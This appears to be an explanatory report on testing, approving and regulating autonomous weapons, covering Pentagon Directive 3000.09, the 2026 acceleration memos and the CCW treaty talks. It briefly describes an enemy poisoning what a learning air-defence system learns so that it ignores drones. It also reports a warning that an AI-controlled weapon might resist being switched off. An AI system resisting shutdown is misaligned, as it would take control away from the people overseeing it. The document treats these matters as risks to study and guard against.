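Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it goes into use. Before development they check, among other things, that the test plans are adequate and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before use they check that the tests took place "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions", that a lawyer has reviewed the weapon and that somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings.

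Several kinds of weapon don't need this review. The most important exemption is for weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and an operator can intervene. Patriot's defence against missiles appears to qualify. The exemption is reasonable, because such weapons have to react quickly and mostly fire at missiles and drones. But because of it, the senior review would probably not have examined the kind of weapon that shot down the two aircraft. Exempt weapons still have to go through the directive's tests.

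The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether anyone has used the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it. When the organisation asked in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The reviewers may have approved weapons in secret, or the services may have kept to weapons that didn't need approval.

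### Testing again after every change

The directive requires testing of any change made after the first operational tests, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. As with driverless cars, it is hard to say when a change to a learned component is substantial.

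The directive also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly when it misbehaves. This is sensible, but quick changes leave little time for thorough re-testing. If an enemy introduced new decoys every two weeks and a full set of tests took three months, a fully tested version would always be about six sets of decoys out of date. A practical compromise is to repeat a fixed set of automated tests after each change, including a test for every recorded failure, and save live trials for larger changes. The automated tests can show that old faults have not returned, but they are weak evidence about new ones.

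A weapon that keeps learning in the field changes without anyone deciding to change it. Haugh and colleagues observe that testers normally judge a system as it is today, but with such a weapon they would have to predict what it might become. An enemy could also influence what it learns. If harmless drones flew the same route past a learning air-defence system every night for a month, the system might learn to ignore them, and the next night they could carry bombs. The simplest protection is to switch off learning in the field, collect the data, and release an update after testing it, although the weapon then adapts more slowly.

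Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required humans to review and approve AI-generated software changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

In 1983, Congress created an office for operational testing so that somebody outside the services that buy the weapons would judge the results. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes, judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards, and decides when changes need re-testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant. The cut was badly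 timed, because autonomous weapons need more testing than conventional ones.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum to speed up the military's use of AI. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears still to apply. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", so the memorandum doesn't abandon assurance, though those words set no threshold. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions. These matter to testers because they determine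 which weapons need the senior review.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one new organisation is expected to handle development and developmental testing, and another to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. Testers who work closely with users can find problems sooner. But a commander whose job is to get autonomous weapons into service quickly has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favourably, which makes an independent office more important. The plans are moving fast. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new deadlines only two months after the announcement.

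Monitoring after release is uneven. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because not all the projects were weapons and some were at an early stage, when a plan for monitoring is easier to build in than it would be later.

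Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones goes furthest in speeding up approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main provisions. Officials must give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

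Interim approval is a form of staged release, and it can work well if somebody decides beforehand which results would end it. The rule on repeated reviews avoids wasted effort, but it is risky if officials look for material changes only in the weapon, because an enemy can make an old safety review worthless by changing the drones. A refusal now takes more paperwork and attracts more attention, which gives a tired official with a doubtful test report a reason to approve. The memorandum does not change the rules for using these weapons or authorise anyone to compromise public safety, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement.

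### What waiting costs

There is a strong case for fielding a weapon quickly when the enemy is already attacking. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft also destroyed at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, according to the Defense Science Board, and some of those missiles might have killed far more than three people. More people might have died if the army had kept Patriot out of the war until it had gone 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake.

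Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a group of bases, and a new weapon would stop half of the attacks. Delaying the weapon for another six months of testing would result in six more deaths. If those tests have a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise bring down a friendly helicopter with 20 people on board, they would save two lives on average, so the commander should use the weapon now and continue testing it. But if one of the bases is next to a civilian airport, and the fault could bring down an airliner with 150 people on board, the tests would save 15 lives on average, and the commander should finish them before using the weapon, at least at that base.

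The memorandum is right to count delay as a risk, provided that officials estimate the risk of unintended engagements just as carefully. That risk is easier to estimate for a gun that shoots at drones over a base than for a weapon that finds and attacks vehicles in a town. Early use in a town also usually benefits soldiers while putting civilians at risk of being killed by mistake, and nobody has asked those civilians whether they would rather wait for the tests.

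## Whether weapons that cannot be predicted should be prohibited

Many governments and campaigners want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Their legal argument has five steps.

1. The law of war permits an attack only if the attacker can foresee its effects well enough to limit the harm to civilians.
2. Nobody can foresee the effects of some autonomous weapons that well.
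3. Testing does not supply the missing foresight.
4. So attacking with those weapons is unlawful.
5. So states should agree to prohibit them.

Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, because a weapon that is already unlawful may not need a new treaty. Diplomats argue mostly about whether to have a treaty, and engineers about whether testing is enough.

### What the law requires of an attacker

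The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. They may not use a weapon they cannot direct at a specific military target, or one whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be.

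The proportionality rule depends on how much civilian harm the attacker expects. A commander who had good reason to expect one civilian death has not broken the rule if a shell kills ten. But commanders cannot apply the rule without any idea whether a weapon will kill one civilian or a hundred.

Autonomous weapons make this harder because, as A News explains, the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon at noon to look for tanks, and it finds one at 12:40, just after an ambulance has stopped beside the tank. A gunner who saw the ambulance would have to reconsider. The weapon will attack anyway unless engineers have given it a reliable way to detect the problem, or someone is watching and can recall it.

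SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, considers it well established that the law permits only limited reliance on autonomous weapons, but finds that the limits remain in dispute. One open question is what counts as a "specific military objective" for a weapon that works from a stored description of its targets. For example, one particular tank clearly qualifies, but "any tank in this valley before two o'clock" may not.

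Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. To review an autonomous weapon, lawyers need testers to tell them how often it attacks the wrong target and in which conditions. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

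### Which weapons are unpredictable

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a recognised role in promoting the law of war, wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain (ICRC, 2022). In a later legal paper, the ICRC (2026) is particularly concerned about weapons that work in opaque ways, for example because machine learning lets them change after activation. It argues that such weapons are potentially indiscriminate by nature because the user lacks control over their effects.

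Understanding how a weapon works is different from being able to predict its effects. An anti-personnel mine is easy to understand, since it explodes when somebody steps on it, but nobody can predict whether that person will be a soldier or a child. Conversely, the neural network in a weapon that attacks large ships may be impossible to explain, yet the weapon's effects may be easy to predict in a stretch of sea where the only large ships are enemy warships. A ban on "non-deterministic" weapons would not address the problem of unpredictable effects, since even a mine is deterministic.

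Arthur Holland Michel drew a related distinction in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in tests. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. All autonomous systems are operationally unpredictable to some degree because they have to respond to things their operators cannot see. For example, nobody can predict which way a drone will turn in an unmapped tunnel. This unpredictability is dangerous if the drone is choosing whom to shoot, but harmless if it is only mapping the tunnel.

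Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) traces many possible failures to data. Smoke can hide part of a scene, an enemy can plant false signals, and a battlefield always varies more than the data used to build and test the system. A weapon can therefore cause unintended harm while working as designed. Commanders can be sure that such failures will happen, but not what form they will take.

UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents relies on Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail disastrously. It adds that commanders may not want a predictable weapon, because an enemy could learn to counter it. They may also prefer radio silence to a link that would let someone monitor and stop the weapon.

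Some of the paper's technical points are out of date. For example, it considered formal proofs about machine-learning systems impossible at the time, but engineers can now prove some properties of small networks. The claim that accidents are inevitable is also not enough to justify a ban, since it applies to nuclear power stations as well. UNIDIR, which did not call for a ban, wanted governments to consider such accidents when deciding whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, including accidents that the rules protecting civilians do not cover. An unmanned boat that fired on a neighbouring country's warship in peacetime, for instance, could start a war without hitting any civilians.

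### Whether testing can supply the missing foresight

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that testing cannot ensure predictability because nobody understands or controls the inner workings of these systems. "We cannot measure what we do not know to measure," they write. They support this with scenarios rather than experiments. In one, commanders tell a weapon to reduce the sound of gunfire, and it attacks building sites and fireworks.

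Trials near a building site would probably expose that weapon. The general claim is also too strong, because random sampling counts failures that nobody had thought of. However, testers would have to sample the situations in which the weapon will fight, and nobody knows these before a war. Colijn and Podar are more convincing about what they call degradation, in which a weapon becomes less accurate as a war changes its surroundings. Soldiers may start wearing different uniforms, for instance, so an error rate that testers measured in spring may be wrong by autumn.

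They also warn that a weapon might resist being switched off. This warning is hard to apply to software that only labels vehicles in pictures, since such software makes no plans that a shutdown could disrupt. The concern is more serious for a weapon controlled by an AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps.

Opponents of a special ban reply that tests exist to expose such faults. Few weapons are reliable when engineers first build them. If trials show that one confuses buses with tanks, reviewers should reject it or send it back for repair. If it passes realistic trials, the objection to it becomes much weaker, and a ban would forbid a weapon that works. This is a good answer for faults that appear in ordinary conditions, but a poor one for faults that an enemy discovers later, as attackers did with KataGo after years of apparently superhuman play. It also depends on officials acting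 on a bad result when they are under pressure to approve a weapon.

Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, accepts much of the technical criticism but draws a different conclusion. She argues that generative AI, which produces text, images or plans, is "highly unsuitable" for weapons, partly because it makes things up, reasons badly about space and cannot check whether it has carried out a task correctly. Some of her evidence is old, including tests in which the best accuracy on spatial reasoning was 53% and others that used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Later models are much better at mathematics and many other tasks, so these results are weak evidence about a weapon built today. But a better average score would not show how the weapon behaves when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

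She proposes strict testing instead of a ban. Since weapons move too fast for people to supervise them properly, she wants people to certify them beforehand, after both physical trials and simulations. She proposes that the UN, NATO and interested countries jointly develop detailed test protocols and invest in shared ranges, partly because the United States has cut its testing staff.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its restriction on such weapons, along with one other. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that the company would not knowingly endanger American troops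 and civilians. He added that such weapons needed oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Amodei's objection depends on the state of the technology, so better evidence could remove it. He did not ask for a permanent ban. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. He gave no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the models fell short. Still, when a company turns down a customer because its product is too unreliable, its judgment deserves some weight, since suppliers usually have an incentive to sell.

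### Shells and soldiers are unpredictable too

An artillery crew cannot predict exactly where a shell will land but knows roughly how the shells will spread. Suppose half of them land within 50 metres of the aiming point and the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. Then about 6% land more than 100 metres away, and only about one in 65,000 lands more than 200 metres away. A commander can use these figures to decide whether to fire at a target 200 metres from a school. The real risk is higher because crews sometimes enter the wrong coordinates, but armies have long experience of that mistake too.

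Being far from soldiers gives civilians much less protection when an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target. The weapon may mistake a school bus for a troop carrier and hit it directly, several kilometres from the nearest soldier, and a more accurate missile would make this mistake deadlier.

Soldiers also misidentify people, and some kill civilians out of anger or revenge, which a machine does not feel. A fair comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons has to count those deaths. But officers know a great deal about how people go wrong, and nobody has comparable experience with neural networks. Officers can anticipate, for example, that a frightened sentry may shoot at a car that fails to stop, and they can train and position sentries accordingly.

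Soldiers differ from one another far more than copies of a program do, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. A lawyer who looks only at expected harm will miss the risk of simultaneous mistakes, because an average of ten wrong attacks a day could mean ten every day, or 1,000 on one day in 100 and none on the others. An Article 36 review should therefore assess the worst plausible day as well as the average one.

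After a soldier shoots the wrong person, investigators can question him and a court can punish him. His explanation may be false, but investigators can check it. After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators could examine the rule that had classified the Tornado as a missile and see that it was too broad. If a neural network had made the classification, they might have learned what it got wrong without learning why, and the commander could not have known whether the network would repeat the mistake. This uncertainty is a strong reason to withdraw a weapon after an unexplained mistake, but a weaker reason to ban one with a good record.

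### How much predictability is sufficient

The ICRC's word "sufficiently" does not specify how predictable a weapon's effects must be. One reasonable reading is that a commander can predict them well enough if the remaining uncertainty would not change the decision to attack.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar and judges that an expected loss of up to two civilian lives would not be excessive. If the weapon picks the wrong target, it may kill 30 people, so the chance of a wrong attack must be at most one in 15. After 20 trials without a mistake, that chance could still be as high as 14%, or 4.2 expected deaths, which is more than the commander would accept. After 60 trials without a mistake, it could be no higher than about 5%, or 1.5 expected deaths, and the commander can go ahead. If a wrong attack could kill 300 people, the testers would need about 450 trials.

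Real proportionality judgements are harder, because no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a radar. The trials also have to resemble the attack. But the example shows that the same weapon, with the same test record, can be predictable enough for one attack and not for another, which a list of prohibited weapons would not reflect.

### Limits on time, area and targets

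A commander can also make an attack more predictable by giving the weapon fewer opportunities for error, for example by reducing the area it searches. Suppose a weapon passes 200 civilian vehicles while searching for a tank, and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for its target. It has an 18% chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle. In a search area a tenth of the size, it might pass only 20 civilian vehicles, and the chance would fall to 2%.

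These figures still depend on the error rate. If dust or a new paint scheme raises it to one in 20, the chance of attacking a civilian is 64% even in the smaller area. The limits are much more dependable if the area contains no civilians, because then it hardly matters how the weapon's software goes wrong. A weapon that can fire only inside an empty stretch of sea is like the car whose monitor can always stop it before the wall. The guarantee holds as long as the weapon locates itself correctly and no civilian ship enters the area. A short time limit makes the second condition more likely to hold, because the commander's information has less time to go out of date.

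Restricting the type of target removes another source of error. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls on states to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to its normal route by the afternoon. A weapon restricted to tanks does not have to determine whether a bus is carrying troops. But it can still mistake the bus for a tank, so this restriction works best together with limits on area.

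The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. This proposal does not depend on unpredictability, since a weapon that always shot people who were surrendering would behave predictably but unlawfully.

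An opaque weapon can be predictable enough to defend a ship against missiles far from civilian traffic, or to attack radars in an empty desert. No comparable conditions would make it predictable enough to search a town for hours. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons where nobody can put a low enough limit on the harm, but not to prohibit every weapon that contains a neural network.

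### Whether a treaty would add anything

The United States has long maintained that existing law is adequate for judging these weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that states should encourage innovation that protects civilians instead of stigmatising or banning the technology. One of its examples was munitions that destroy or disable themselves so that they don't endanger civilians later. Russia has been firmer, telling a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

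Supporters of a treaty banning unpredictable weapons face a difficulty, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and banning the others could deprive an army of a weapon that kills fewer civilians than the alternative.

Existing law leaves each government to decide, usually in secret, whether its own weapons are predictable enough. A treaty could set minimum tests and prohibit particular uses, so that officials would not have to reargue the question for every weapon. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a useful precedent. The law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks, but mines went on maiming civilians, so most of the world's states agreed to ban them.

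A ban on mines is easier to check than a ban on drones that attack without a person's approval. Anybody who digs up a mine can see what it is, but a drone that needs approval may look identical to one that doesn't. An army could switch from one to the other with a software update.

Cummings's more practical objection to bans is that the AI in a weapon may be the same as the AI in a household device or an airliner's route planner. This would be a decisive objection to banning the software itself, but it is less persuasive against a ban on certain weapons or uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits using toxic chemicals as weapons but lets industry use many of the same chemicals for peaceful purposes. A treaty could also include her own proposal, since states could agree on the tests a weapon must pass before anyone may use it.

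### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons.

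The July 2026 draft contained much of the argument from unpredictability. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 prohibited the use of these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Other paragraphs covered testing in realistic and variable conditions, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The draft also required traceability and explainability.

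The group adopted a weaker text in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, or to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames changes that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility in areas such as the exercise of human judgement.

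The text keeps some of the substance of the words it lost. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch notes that the text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war and affirms the need for human control and judgement. Losing the word "explainability" may do little harm, since a well-tested weapon in a well-chosen area can be predictable without being explainable. Losing "predictable" and "reliable" is worse, because testers can measure both properties and a reviewer could have demanded figures for them.

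The group's definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to the United Nations' transcript of the last evening's session, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on a system's capability, regardless of what its designers intended. A particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves counts as a "specific group of targets", but a general category such as all tanks does not, and the definition still covers a weapon that selects its own targets within such a category.

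Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. It stated that the elements create no new legal obligations and that each state will carry out legal reviews under its existing duties. It also said that nobody should read the text as requiring states to share source code or training data. Without access to either, other countries would find it hard to check a claim that a weapon is predictable.

### The votes and the November conference

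Most governments want to go further. In November 2025, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for the elements to be completed with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee backed a stronger call, this time to negotiate an instrument, according to A News.

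The CCW's members met in Geneva the following month for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says several American allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, also preferred a non-binding agreement. It lists China and Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to.

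The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have a new mandate to develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they are to recommend whether it should be legally binding. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

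The new mandate gives the experts time to restore the measurable requirements they dropped in September, but any state that objected then can object again. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate in the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or among themselves, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come sooner and be stricter than anything CCW members agree on, but it would probably not bind the countries with the largest programmes to build them.
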